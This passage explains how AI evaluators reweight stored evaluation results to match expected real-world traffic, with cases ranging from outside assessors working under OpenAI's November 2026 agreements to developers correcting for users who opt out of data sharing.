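Evaluators who can't see production traffic have the clearest need for reweighting. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a list of resources they may receive, including model checkpoints, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The list doesn't mention customers' conversations, so even an assessor inside the company may have to work from evaluation results and summary statistics about traffic.

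A company launching its first product has no earlier conversations to rerun. It can instead reweight its evaluation results to match the mix of requests it expects, and try several plausible mixes to see how much the forecast depends on that guess.

Analysts of past evaluations may have stored results but no longer have access to the model, or to the tools and accounts it used. In that case, they can't generate new responses and have to reweight the old ones, despite problems with overlap and hidden confounding.

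Developers with logs may also need weights to account for traffic that they can't rerun. OpenAI's simulation used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve its models. If health questions make up 5% of those conversations but 8% of all traffic, each simulated health conversation should get a weight of 1.6. This corrects the share of health questions, but it doesn't account for any difference in their content, and people who withhold their data may ask more sensitive ones.
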